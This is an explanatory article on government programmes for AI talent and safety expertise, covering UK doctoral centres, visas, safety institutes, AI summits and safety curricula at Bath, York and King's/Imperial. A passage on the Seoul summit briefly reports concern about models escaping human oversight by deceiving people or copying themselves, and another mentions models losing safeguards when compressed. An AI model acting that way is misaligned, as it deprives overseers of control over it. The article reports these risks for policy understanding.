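# Government programmes for AI talent, training and safety expertise

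## What these programmes are and how they began

Government programmes for AI talent use public money and immigration rules to give a country more people who can build artificial intelligence systems and make them safe. They work through universities, visa offices and government hiring. On 31 October 2023 the British government published a £118 million "skills package" for AI that included most of these kinds of programme. The next day governments, researchers and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first of a series of international AI summits.

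In *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*, the UK government promised £117 million for 12 Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs), university units that take in a group of PhD students each year and train them together. Another £1 million would help AI researchers and engineers from abroad pay to move to Britain. The government also promised 15 scholarships for international students of science and technology, a pilot scholarship for school pupils who had excelled in the International Science Olympiads, and a visa scheme to bring early-career AI researchers to the UK for internships and placements. It did not say how much any of these three schemes would cost. The trading firm XTX Markets gave the founding donation for the olympiad pilot.

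Ministers had already listed the £117 million on 18 July 2022, in the action plan for the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022). The government mentioned it again in March 2023, in *Plan to forge a better Britain through science and technology unveiled*, and in June, in *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, but left it out of the headline total both times. The October announcement included it in the total, though further down it described the money as "previously-announced". The only new money in that total was £1 million for the relocation fund. The October announcement also named the winning universities for the first time, but the summit determined little beyond the date of that news, since UKRI had asked for outline bids by 23 February 2023 and full proposals by 13 July.

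UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's largest public funder of research and brings together seven research councils and two other bodies. Each council distributes government money for research in a group of disciplines, usually after other researchers have judged the bids. Ministers decide roughly how much to spend and on what, and the council chooses which bids to fund. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council handled the bids for the AI centres.

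Companies and universities add money or in-kind support to such grants, which officials call leverage. In October 2023, UKRI put these contributions at £110 million for the 12 centres. Six months later the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), gave a House of Lords committee a figure of £71 million. The lower figure may exclude the universities' own contributions, but Donelan did not break it down.

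### The five instruments

Doctoral centres are the slowest of the instruments and among the most expensive per person trained. A government that funds a centre mainly pays for "studentships", each of which covers a PhD student's living allowance (the stipend), the university's fee and a smaller sum for travel and materials. The rest of the money pays for the staff who run the centre and its shared courses. UKRI's call asked for five cohorts, normally of at least ten students each, on four-year doctorates. The first cohort started in the academic year 2024 to 2025 and should finish in about 2028, around six years after ministers first listed the money. The last will finish in about 2032. Donelan expected the 12 centres and an earlier group of 16 to support up to 1,900 students in total, or £114,000 or more of public money per student.

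Shorter courses reach more people sooner. The main British example is the conversion course, a master's degree in AI or data science for graduates of other subjects, which takes about a year full time. The government funds scholarships for these courses or persuades companies to fund them. In 2019, under an agreement with industry called the *AI Sector Deal*, the UK government planned 2,500 conversion places, up to 1,000 of them with government scholarships. By October 2023 it counted more than 2,600 scholarships, aimed at disadvantaged groups, for £26 million, or about £10,000 each. Graduates of these courses can go into technical jobs, but few could go straight into original research on whether an AI system is safe.

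"AI skills" can also mean knowing how to use AI at work, which takes much less training. In January 2026 UK ministers expanded a scheme of free courses in this for every adult, with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, according to the government's *Free AI training for all*. Some of the courses last less than 20 minutes, according to Digitalisation World's *UK expands AI programme to hone workforce skills*. A single count of people trained that combines these learners with doctoral students has no useful meaning.

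A research grant funds a piece of work and does not lead to a degree. It pays for the time of someone who already has a doctorate or equivalent standing, and often the wages of a small team. A fellowship is a grant attached to a named person. The best-known British ones in this field are the Turing AI Fellowships, which began with £46 million. In June 2023, two established researchers received awards totalling £8 million. UKRI (2026) announced 20 more fellows on 16 November 2026, with over £39 million in funding. Three hold awards meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK. The other 17 are experts who will use AI in other disciplines, including a professor at the London School of Economics who will extract information from more than a million handwritten wills. Fellows are already experts when the grant begins, so the grants train new people only indirectly, through the junior researchers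 a fellow takes on.

Visas require almost no government spending. They remove an obstacle, so people trained abroad can arrive within months. The clearest example is the talent visa, a route for people judged exceptional in their field, usually without a job offer or a salary threshold. In April 2018 the UK government said it would double its visas of this kind to 2,000 a year. By 2022 it had added routes for staff of fast-growing companies, graduates of leading foreign universities and employees moving between offices of international firms. Applicants or their employers pay much of the cost. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, welcomed the October 2023 package but complained in *New funding to develop skills needed for AI and health solutions announced* (2023) that the UK had just raised immigration fees that were already far above those of its European neighbours.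 Relocation grants offset part of such costs.

Direct hiring means that the government employs the specialists itself. The October 2023 package included no direct hiring, but at the summit two days later the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A safety institute is a government body that employs specialists to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Its staff need these skills when they start, so the delay is the months it takes to recruit them, and the government has to offer enough to draw them away from companies and universities.

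Visas and direct hiring work quickly because they bring in people whom someone else has already spent years training. A country that relies on them alone adds nothing to the supply of trained people. Doctoral centres do add to it, but a centre opened in response to this year's AI systems will produce its first graduates four or five years later, when the systems will be different.

### From 2017 to the first doctoral centres

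Canada started first, when its federal government announced C$125 million for a national programme on 22 March 2017. The programme is administered by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that supports scientists across many universities. CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* calls it the first national AI strategy in the world. Amii (2017) reported from Edmonton the next day that the purpose was to strengthen research and recruit talent. Amii is one of the three AI institutes at the centre of the strategy, with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

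Canada spent much of this money on senior researchers. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme funds them to join Canadian universities or stay there, and students then come to work with them. A year later, the British government decided to fund students directly. Its plan of April 2018 promised 200 extra PhDs a year in AI and related subjects by 2020–21, and at least 1,000 government-backed PhD places at any one time by 2025. The same plan included the industry-funded master's degrees, the Turing fellowships and the larger quota of talent visas, so four of the five instruments were already planned five years before the Bletchley Park summit.

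The first 16 AI doctoral centres came out of this plan. The government announced the money in 2018 and named the centres, at 14 universities, on 21 February 2019. UKRI provided £100 million, industrial partners such as Google and Rolls-Royce £78 million and the universities £23 million, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019). That report gives a total of 1,000 students over five years, whereas UKRI gives around 1,000 over eight. Both can be right, since five yearly intakes of students who each stay four years take eight years to finish. Ministers presented the same centres again that October as part of a £370 million plan for PhD places, a precedent for how the £117 million was treated in 2023. Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) pointed out that the funding dated from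 the year before.

Safety was already among the subjects. King's College London led a centre in "safe and trusted" AI, and another, at Bath, was devoted entirely to accountable, responsible and transparent AI. The Bath centre planned to train at least 60 PhD students, some of them from engineering, social science and policy, according to the University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019). Most of the other centres applied AI to a particular field, such as medicine, music or the environment. The 12 centres of 2023 are split in much the same way. York's covers the safety of autonomous systems over their working life and one of Edinburgh's covers trustworthy language technology, while others cover farming, digital health and the media.

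### Safety institutes and summits from 2023

The Bletchley Park summit led governments to set up AI safety institutes, which needed staff. The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain, and Canada opened one in November 2024. Bletchley Park was also the first in a series of summits. Each has a different host, brings together governments, AI companies and researchers, and usually produces a joint declaration with no legal force.

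| Date | Place | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit |
| 2027 | Geneva, Switzerland | Planned |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Planned |

The summit series dropped "safety" from its title after the first meeting, and its agenda changed too. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* describes a shift from the risks of AI at Bletchley Park to ethics and inclusion in Seoul, and then to putting shared principles into practice in Paris. New Delhi was the largest gathering so far; Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and its exhibition. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published the week of the New Delhi summit by the London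 research institute Chatham House, concluded that little progress on international governance was likely. The series still has no permanent organisation. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes informal rules, an improvised secretariat and agendas set by the host. The summits' main effect on talent programmes is probably on their timing, because a host government wants something to announce.

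### The turn to growth in 2025 and 2026

Canada had begun to shift towards commercial use earlier. The second phase of its strategy, funded with C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget, put commercial use of AI first among its three aims, although C$208 million went to CIFAR for research and talent over ten years (Government of Canada, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). In June 2026 a new strategy, AI for All, raised the funding to C$2.3 billion. It includes C$130 million for bringing research to market and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). Canada is also keeping its original instrument, the AI chairs, and will increase their number from 143 to nearly 200 (University Affairs, 2026, *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*).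 Skilled workers from abroad will also get faster entry.

In Britain the change came with a new industrial strategy, the government's plan to strengthen chosen sectors of the economy. In June 2025 the prime minister launched TechFirst, a £187 million programme to teach digital and AI skills in schools and communities (UK government, *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*). It cost more than the 12 doctoral centres and served a far wider public. By January 2026 ministers wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and had set aside up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies. UKRI presented even the Turing fellowships of November 2026 as support for the industrial strategy.

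Safety work still received funding, increasingly under the name of security. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included £60 million to invest in British AI companies and a new centre in Manchester to develop talent. The institute's increase is slightly more than the 12 doctoral centres received for eight and a half years of training, and it pays for testing and research inside government.

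## Saying what the programme is for: growth, safety or diplomacy

Ministers have given three reasons for funding AI training: trained people make the economy grow, they allow the state to judge whether AI systems are safe, and they give a country weight in negotiations with other governments. Ministers usually give all three at once, which makes a programme easier to announce but harder to design. An official who drafts a call for doctoral centres, for example, has to decide whom the universities may admit, what they must teach and which results they must report, and the right choices depend on why the government is paying.

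### Growth and the problem of poaching

The economic case for these programmes is that companies, left to themselves, train too few people. Suppose a company spends £100,000 teaching a graduate to do AI research, after which her work is worth £50,000 a year more. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her most of that £50,000 as extra salary. The first company must then match the offer or lose her, and either way it may never recover its £100,000. Managers expect this, so they train fewer people than they would if trainees were certain to stay, and they try to hire other companies' staff instead. This leaves the whole industry short of skilled people, yet no single company gains by ending the shortage. Economists call this a market failure. A government can pay for the training and recover some of the cost, because it taxes the graduate's work whichever company in the country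 employs her.

Gary Becker pointed out a gap in this argument in *Human Capital* (1964). If many employers want a skill, the trainee herself gains through higher pay, so she has a reason to pay for the training, either in fees or by accepting low wages while she learns. Doctoral students do something like this when they live on a stipend for four years. On Becker's account, public money needs a further justification, such as that the trainee cannot borrow against her future salary, or that the training benefits people other than her and her employer. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke partly restored the older argument in the late 1990s. They showed that employers often do pay for general skills, because workers cannot move freely and rivals cannot easily tell how good they are. But some trained workers eventually leave, and their next employers benefit from training they did not pay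 for, so companies train fewer people than they should.

Both of Becker's further conditions probably hold for AI research degrees. Few students could borrow the £114,000 or more that a British doctoral place costs the public, and much of what doctoral students discover goes into papers that anyone can use. High salaries at AI companies weaken the case, since they give students a strong reason to invest in their own training. The growth argument is therefore strongest for long research training with published results, and weaker for a placement that mainly teaches one company's methods, which that company has good reason to fund.

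Officials seldom go through these steps in public. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at ministers' request, based his case on an estimated gap between the supply of AI professionals and demand for them. In 2022 Britain had more graduates from AI-related courses than any other country in Europe (46,000, against 32,000 in Germany), but fewer per head than Finland, and employers wanted more. Such a gap is not in itself a market failure, because salaries may rise until enough people train. Clifford conceded that the estimates were "imprecise and outdated"; the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market was in 2020. He still proposed training tens of thousands of people by 2030, and asked the government to measure the gap first. UKRI has since promised to address "specific market failures" in AI, but has not named any.

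A country faces the same problem as a company, because foreign employers can poach the people it trains. If a researcher trains in Bristol and moves to California, British taxpayers have paid for training that benefits the American economy. Clifford's answer was to compete for people as well as train them. He wanted Britain to raise its share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers and to build a headhunting service as good as those of leading AI companies. He thought the benefits could be large if a single recruit founded the next DeepMind or OpenAI. This argument is different from the one about poaching, and an official who believed it would spend heavily on a few exceptional people and might not fund thousands of ordinary training places at all.

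### Safety and the developer's word

A government that cannot examine an AI model itself learns about it mainly from the company that built it, which has an interest in what the government concludes. The company bears the cost of delaying a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so even a company with honest and able staff will tend to do less safety research than the public would want. The state can require companies to publish their test results, or it can pay outside firms to check them, but officials still need to know whether the tests were adequate. A finding that a model gave no useful help with a biological weapon is weak evidence if the testers gave up after a few attempts.

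Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described some of the dangers at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Testing for either danger takes skills that few civil servants have.

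The safety argument is for a small number of very capable people. By January 2026 the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested 30 advanced models, according to the progress report on Clifford's plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Some came from developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If a hundred good hires are enough, it is fair to ask why safety requires doctoral centres. One reason is that universities, regulators and independent testing firms need such people too. Another is that testers who all learned their methods inside the companies may share the companies' blind spots. Both reasons have some force, but they justify training hundreds of people, perhaps a few thousand, and it is hard to see how they could justify the tens of thousands in Clifford's target.

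### Diplomacy and shared tests

Summit declarations have no legal force, so a government that signs one has to persuade the others that it is serious. Money already committed and experts already in post help, because they are hard to fake. Experts who test advanced models also give a government findings that it can trade with other countries. Clifford made this point in a plan about growth, calling the safety institute's success "a significant and growing source of international influence". A year later ministers reported that the institute was chairing an international network on measuring and evaluating AI, "amplifying the UK's influence".

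Shared expertise might also help governments check that agreements are being kept. Suppose several governments agreed that no company should release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Each government would need people who could measure that ability. They would also have to use similar tests, or they would disagree about whether a model had it. At Seoul, ministers planned for their safety institutes to share good practice and test data and work together on testing guidelines.

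Tests can check an agreement only if it contains something to measure, and the Seoul ministers had not yet settled how capable a model must be before its risks count as severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. Testers also need access to the models, either granted by companies or required by law. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text at Seoul, so common methods among the countries that did sign would not by themselves allow anyone to check a promise from China.

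### How British ministers have put it

All three reasons appear in the press release for the October 2023 skills package. The UK government called it "critical" to cultivate top researchers who could drive progress in "crucial areas like AI safety", and in the same sentence promised that the whole country would benefit from AI. It presented the summit as "another signal" of Britain's determination to lead the world in managing AI's risks. Most of the rest concerned productivity, including faster chest scans, less paperwork for teachers and help for job centre staff. Donelan, then technology secretary, spoke first of better lives and "productivity at work", then of making sure the technology worked safely.

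The description of the doctoral centres is more revealing than these phrases because it covers how students would spend their time. Every student would be trained in "responsible, trustworthy, and safe AI", but their own research would be in areas of national priority. Ministers gave healthcare, new treatments and productivity in the National Health Service as examples. Growth and public services therefore determined what most students would work on for four years, although the safety centre at York was an exception.

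Clifford's plan came from a new government, and its main purpose was openly growth. He discussed the safety institute in a chapter on the foundations for AI, alongside data centres and skills, and recommended expanding the institute. He also argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He thought a country with leading AI companies of its own would gain economically and have influence over the values and safety of future systems. On this view, growth is a route to safety. But a government with a national champion also has a reason to treat it leniently.

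By January 2026 ministers were calling safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". The reasoning is plausible, since a hospital will not buy a diagnostic system it distrusts. It also gives a finance ministry a reason to pay for safety work. But the argument covers only the risks that customers notice. A model could be reliable enough for banks to use and still help someone attack a power station, and the banks would not lose confidence in it until after the attack.

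UKRI published its first strategic framework for AI on 19 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. In the foreword, Charlotte Deane, head of the research council that had handled the doctoral centres, wrote that over £1.6 billion would go directly to the AI sector and help lay the foundations for growth. She also wrote of a "duty" to ensure that people deploy AI safely and effectively, and named alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), environmental impact, malicious use and regulation.

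The outcomes that UKRI then set for 2031 do not include anything on alignment or malicious use. Those for skills include more technical experts, more people able to lead AI companies and research groups, and more "commercially fluent" leaders. In a separate chapter on responsible and trustworthy AI, UKRI promised to support safety research but did not say how many people it would train to do it. It put no numbers on its other skills outcomes either. The duty is probably meant sincerely, but officials would find far more guidance in the framework on companies and adoption than on who should study alignment.

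### An American order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Biden kept the purposes apart more clearly in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), than British ministers did. He wanted to attract foreign talent "not just to study, but to stay", so that future companies and technologies would be American. In a separate passage, he wanted the government to increase its own capacity to regulate and govern AI, and to hire specialists in fields from technology to procurement and law. In another, he wanted the United States to lead international discussions on managing the risks.

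Each aim came with instructions and deadlines:

- The Department of Energy had 120 days to set up a pilot that would train 500 new researchers by 2025.
- The State Department had 180 days to start a programme for finding and attracting talent in foreign universities and companies.
- The National Science Foundation, a large federal funder of university research, had 540 days to establish at least four AI research institutes in addition to the existing 25.

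The 500 researchers were a response to rising demand for AI talent, and Biden did not ask that any of them work on safety.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as one of 78 orders and other actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In his opening statement of reasons, he cited diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but not AI. He also told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The deadline for the new research institutes was three months away. A student who began a doctorate in the month Biden signed the order would have been in the second year when Trump revoked it.

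The administration gave a reason specific to AI in July 2025, when officials wrote in its action plan that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan is reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with a "race to achieve global dominance". The plan's workforce measures were mostly for people outside AI research. Officials wanted to spread basic knowledge of AI, retrain workers who lose their jobs to it, and train the electricians and air-conditioning technicians who build data centres. None of the summary's headings concerns bringing researchers from abroad.

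Some safety research survived the change with a new justification. Officials proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, lead a programme on interpretability (the study of why a model produces a particular output), control and resistance to attack. They reasoned that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. A researcher in this field could have moved from a programme justified by public safety to one justified by defence without changing subject, although a military funder may be more selective about who takes part. The emphasis on defence continued in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on cyber defence and American leadership in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

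Stating a programme's purpose also does not guarantee its funding. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan noted that officials had made the National Science Foundation responsible for new AI laboratories, test facilities and workforce programmes, but argued that the administration was "gutting" the agency at the same time.

### Canada, China and the European Union

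Canada has relied mainly on the growth argument since 2017, but it differs from Britain on where growth comes from. Its AI chairs reflect the view that leading researchers come first, and students and companies follow.

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, four months after Canada's announcement. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and training and recruiting leading researchers was a top priority. The council asked universities to establish AI as a separate discipline and to admit more master's and doctoral students. It tied these measures to national security as well as to the economy, as American officials did eight years later.

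The European Union addresses growth and safety in separate documents. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission treated skills as a means to competitiveness, and proposed an AI skills academy and measures to attract researchers from outside the Union. The AI Act of 2024, by contrast, legally requires each member state to give the authorities that enforce it enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. The Act does not specify a number, so governments can argue about what is enough. But this duty is a firmer basis for a hiring budget than a summit declaration, because the Commission can take a member state to court for neglecting it.

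### What governments have promised at the summits

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work on "relevant public sector capability and scientific research". They also agreed to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced models, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI abilities. A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, which did not include China, issued *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a statement on bringing governments and developers together on testing.

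The Seoul ministers said more about skills. They would explore ways to make workers "confident users and developers of AI", and they recognised a need for more international cooperation in "joint research and talent development", including with developing countries. This wording commits them to little, since a government can recognise a need and explore a measure without spending anything. The signatories did not name a sum, a number of training places or a date at either summit. Britain and the United States declined to sign the main statement in Paris.

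The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and it gave skills more prominence than earlier summits had. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the "development of human capital" first among seven pillars. Eighty-nine countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration (Global Government Forum, 2026, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*), but its principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). The meaning of the promise has probably changed too. At Bletchley Park, capability meant scientists and officials who could judge the most advanced models. Human capital is a much broader term, and a government could honour the promise with a school curriculum or a short online course.

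### Old money and new deadlines

Critics of summit announcements say that ministers use them to announce old money again. The £117 million for doctoral centres in 2023 is a clear case, and the New Delhi summit was another. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, led the British delegation and described "more than £1.6 billion in investment" as part of the ambition he was taking to India. UKRI had already committed that sum in its spending settlement. The notes to the UK government's press release, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, list two of the investments as previously announced: up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a supercomputer. UKRI's version of the announcement adds up to £250 million for cloud computing, which dated from July 2025.

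The objection is sound as accounting, because adding up such announcements counts the same money twice, and nobody can credit the summit with spending that would have happened without it. It is a weaker objection to the diplomatic purpose. Other governments mainly want to know whether Britain will have the experts, and the date ministers first announced the cost makes little difference to that.

Defenders of summits reply that a fixed date makes governments decide things they would otherwise put off. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had used the months before Bletchley Park to consult hundreds of people and organisations and to press leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. They also launched the AI Safety Institute. These are good examples, but a minister or a chief executive can do each of them within weeks. Doctoral training is too slow for a summit to hurry in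 the same way. A deadline also doesn't keep a decision in force. Biden may have hurried his order to have it ready for Bletchley Park, but it was revoked before the Paris summit.

### What each purpose means for design

The table gives the choices an official would make if only one purpose mattered.

| | Growth | Safety | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to admit | People likely to work in the country afterwards, from many disciplines | Fewer people, technically strong and interested in testing or safety research | Researchers and officials from partner countries as well as from home |
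| What to teach | Building AI and applying it in chosen industries | Finding out how AI systems fail and how to prevent it | Common testing methods and how governments negotiate |
| Which result to count | Extra output, new companies, private investment | Expert posts filled, dangerous flaws found, better safety methods | Joint tests carried out, skilled staff in partner governments |

These purposes conflict most sharply over people who leave. A Kenyan researcher might take a doctorate in Edinburgh and then go home to run a government testing laboratory in Nairobi. Britain has then lost its investment if the purpose was growth, but has fully succeeded if the purpose was to keep the Seoul promise on talent development. If she instead joins the safety team of an American developer, the British state gains no expertise, but British citizens may still be safer because they use the same models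 as everyone else. A programme that reports only how many graduates stay in Britain would count both outcomes as failures.

A programme's purpose also affects which applications win. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, the technology secretary announced more funding to match master's students with British companies, as part of a package of over £200 million to spread the use of AI. This is a sensible way to promote growth, provided the companies would not have hired the students anyway. An official who wanted safety expertise would send some of these students to regulators and testing laboratories.

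The way a programme is measured can change its purpose. In its delivery plan for 2026 to 2027, UKRI aims to attract at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money over at least five years, across much of its spending on government priorities and business. Applicants will have to say how much private investment they expect. Companies will support research that improves their products more readily than research that might delay a release. If UKRI applied such a target to safety training, universities would have a reason to prefer topics that companies like, and companies might end up paying the people who examine them.

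Large round numbers need similar care. UKRI also wants at least 90% of the doctoral students it funds to have access to relevant AI training, but a university could meet that target even if no students took the training. In January 2026, ministers reported progress towards teaching AI skills to 10 million workers by saying that over one million courses had been delivered. One worker can take several courses, so even for a growth programme, this figure doesn't show how many people learned anything.

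## Deciding what counts as training in safe and trustworthy AI

Officials need a definition of AI safety training before they can count the people who have had it. UKRI used two definitions in its 2023 call for doctoral centres. It expected every student at every centre to have "a strong grounding in responsible AI considerations". It also made "responsible and trustworthy AI" one of seven priority areas in which universities could propose a centre, alongside health, farming, defence and others. UKRI told bidders to keep the two separate because the priority area was for research. The teaching given to every student counts as responsible AI training, but a student is trained in safety research only if their own research is about making AI systems safe or showing that they are safe.

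The priority area was wider than safety. UKRI wanted research into secure and reliable AI that people can investigate when it fails, but also into fairness, bias and ethics. A thesis on whether recruitment software disadvantages older applicants would fit the area well, though most people would not call it safety research.

UKRI asked bidders to describe the teaching for everyone on one page, while the main case could run to ten. It suggested six headings: fairness, inclusivity, privacy, reliability, transparency and accountability. These nearly match Microsoft's published principles for responsible AI, except that Microsoft pairs reliability with safety and privacy with security. UKRI set no minimum number of hours. The assessment had five equally weighted criteria, and training in responsible research was one of four items under one of them. If the judges weighted those four items equally,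 it counted for about 5% of the assessment.

A university could meet this requirement in different ways. One Edinburgh centre has a compulsory second-year course in case studies in AI ethics, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Responsible Research and Innovation*. At York, every thesis is about safety, but responsible AI is still a separate strand of the training. Jennifer Chubb, the sociologist who leads it, explains in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that students draw up action plans and reflect on their placements so that their safety research also serves the public interest. The separation makes sense because a student could prove that a surveillance drone will never crash into anyone without considering whether the police should fly it.

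Research and teaching under these headings fall into roughly four kinds, and a graduate trained in one may know little about the others.

### Ethics and responsible innovation at Bath

The centre at Bath, ART-AI, aims to train people who can make informed and ethical decisions about when to use AI. Its students spend the first year on a master's degree covering three groups of disciplines: computer science, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. According to ART-AI, they choose specialist courses in their home discipline and introductory courses in the other two. They also take four compulsory units, including one on humans and intelligent machines and one that prepares them for interdisciplinary research. Students need 60% overall to enter the research phase. Two-thirds of the year's credits are for taught units and the rest for a project, according to the University of Bath's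 *Department of Computer Science Programme Catalogue 2023/4* (2023).

The resulting theses are more technical than "ethics" might suggest. ART-AI lists one by Joshua Tenn on correcting biases in how people take advice from AI. It says another graduate, Joe Goodier, worked on "out-of-distribution detection" for medical diagnosis. This means recognising when an input is unlike the training data, so that a diagnostic system can refer an odd scan to a doctor instead of guessing. Goodier's subject is safety research, although the centre's name does not include the word "safety".

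The strength of this model is that a lawyer and an engineer learn enough of each other's subject to work together, but neither learns the other's subject in depth. A philosopher who has taken introductory computing courses can ask good questions about a test of an AI system, but probably could not run the test alone.

### Safety assurance at York

York's centre, SAINTS, applies an older engineering tradition to AI. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers have long had to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They call this document a safety case, and they call the wider work of producing and checking such arguments assurance.

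According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, the centre builds on AMLAS, a method in which York researchers had already adapted the approach to machine learning. Engineers who use AMLAS start from a hazard in the whole system, such as a vehicle hitting a pedestrian. They then work out what the learned component must do, for example detect a person at 50 metres in poor light. They set requirements for the training data, test the trained model on data it has not seen, and test it again once it is part of the vehicle. At each step they record the evidence and explain why it is sufficient.

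York chose to train students to keep AI systems safe when the systems and their surroundings change after the initial safety work is finished. Its bid, one of the successful outlines summarised by UKRI (2023), gives the example of a cancer screening service. The service has to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge, but each update could make it less safe for patients or worse for some groups of them. A safety case for last year's version doesn't show that the updated version is safe. Some students therefore work on safe retraining, monitoring, and safety cases that change with the system. Others study how control should pass between a person and a machine, and how the person can oversee the machine effectively.

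The University of York's SAINTS centre plans to train 60 students, about 12 a year, from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computing and engineering. Taught courses and team work make up a large share of the first six months, and students are assessed in groups and individually (University of York, *SAINTS CDT*). Those with little programming experience take a free week-long course before they start. Students spend part of the doctorate on a "research exchange" with one of the centre's over thirty partners (University of York, *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*). One partner is NATS, which handles about 2.5 million flights a year and will have to show that any AI it gives to air traffic controllers is safe.

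It is less clear how much of this concerns the most advanced models. York's introductory reading list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper on how learning systems can go wrong by pursuing a badly specified goal. But Ana MacIntosh, the centre's director of operations, calls AI and robots tools and is "not concerned that they'll run away by themselves". Ibrahim Habli, the centre's director, said in the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) that methods for dealing with safety already existed and nobody needed to "reinvent the wheel". That is fair for a screening service or a warehouse robot, but much more doubtful for a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed use from which to work out the hazards.

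### Formal methods at King's and Imperial

King's College London and Imperial College London have run the Safe and Trusted AI centre (STAI CDT) since 2019. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* calls a system safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and trustworthy when the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in it. The original definition of trustworthy, in King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019), required only that the user "can have confidence". The addition of "well-placed" matters because a persuasive chatbot can win the confidence of people it misleads.

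The centre concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit facts and rules. A researcher can verify such a system by proving mathematically that it will never violate a given requirement, provided that the description of the system is accurate. Testing cannot establish this, because an untested case might still fail.

Omar Adalat's doctoral project, described by STAI CDT, extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Adalat writes safety rules in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. A "shield" then checks each action the system proposes. If the rule is that a delivery robot must never enter a crossing while cars have a green light, the shield blocks any move that would break it, however large the reward. The guarantee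 covers only what the rules specify, so rules that mention only cars would not protect the robot from a cyclist.

Students also take courses in the philosophy and ethics of AI, carry out a group project with companies and take part in a hackathon, according to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*. At one training event, student teams pitched research ideas on AI safety in communications to judges, including a representative of Ofcom, the communications regulator. STAI CDT reports that one team wanted to reduce the risk that a model loses its safeguards when developers compress it to run on a phone.

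The main objection to building a safety centre around symbolic methods is that today's most capable systems are large neural networks. Nobody can express what such a network has learned as a list of rules, so there is little to verify. The universities recognised this problem in their 2023 bid for a successor centre. They argued that the popularity of neural networks made symbolic AI skills more necessary, but proposed to teach both approaches and how to combine them.

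### Evaluation and alignment of advanced models

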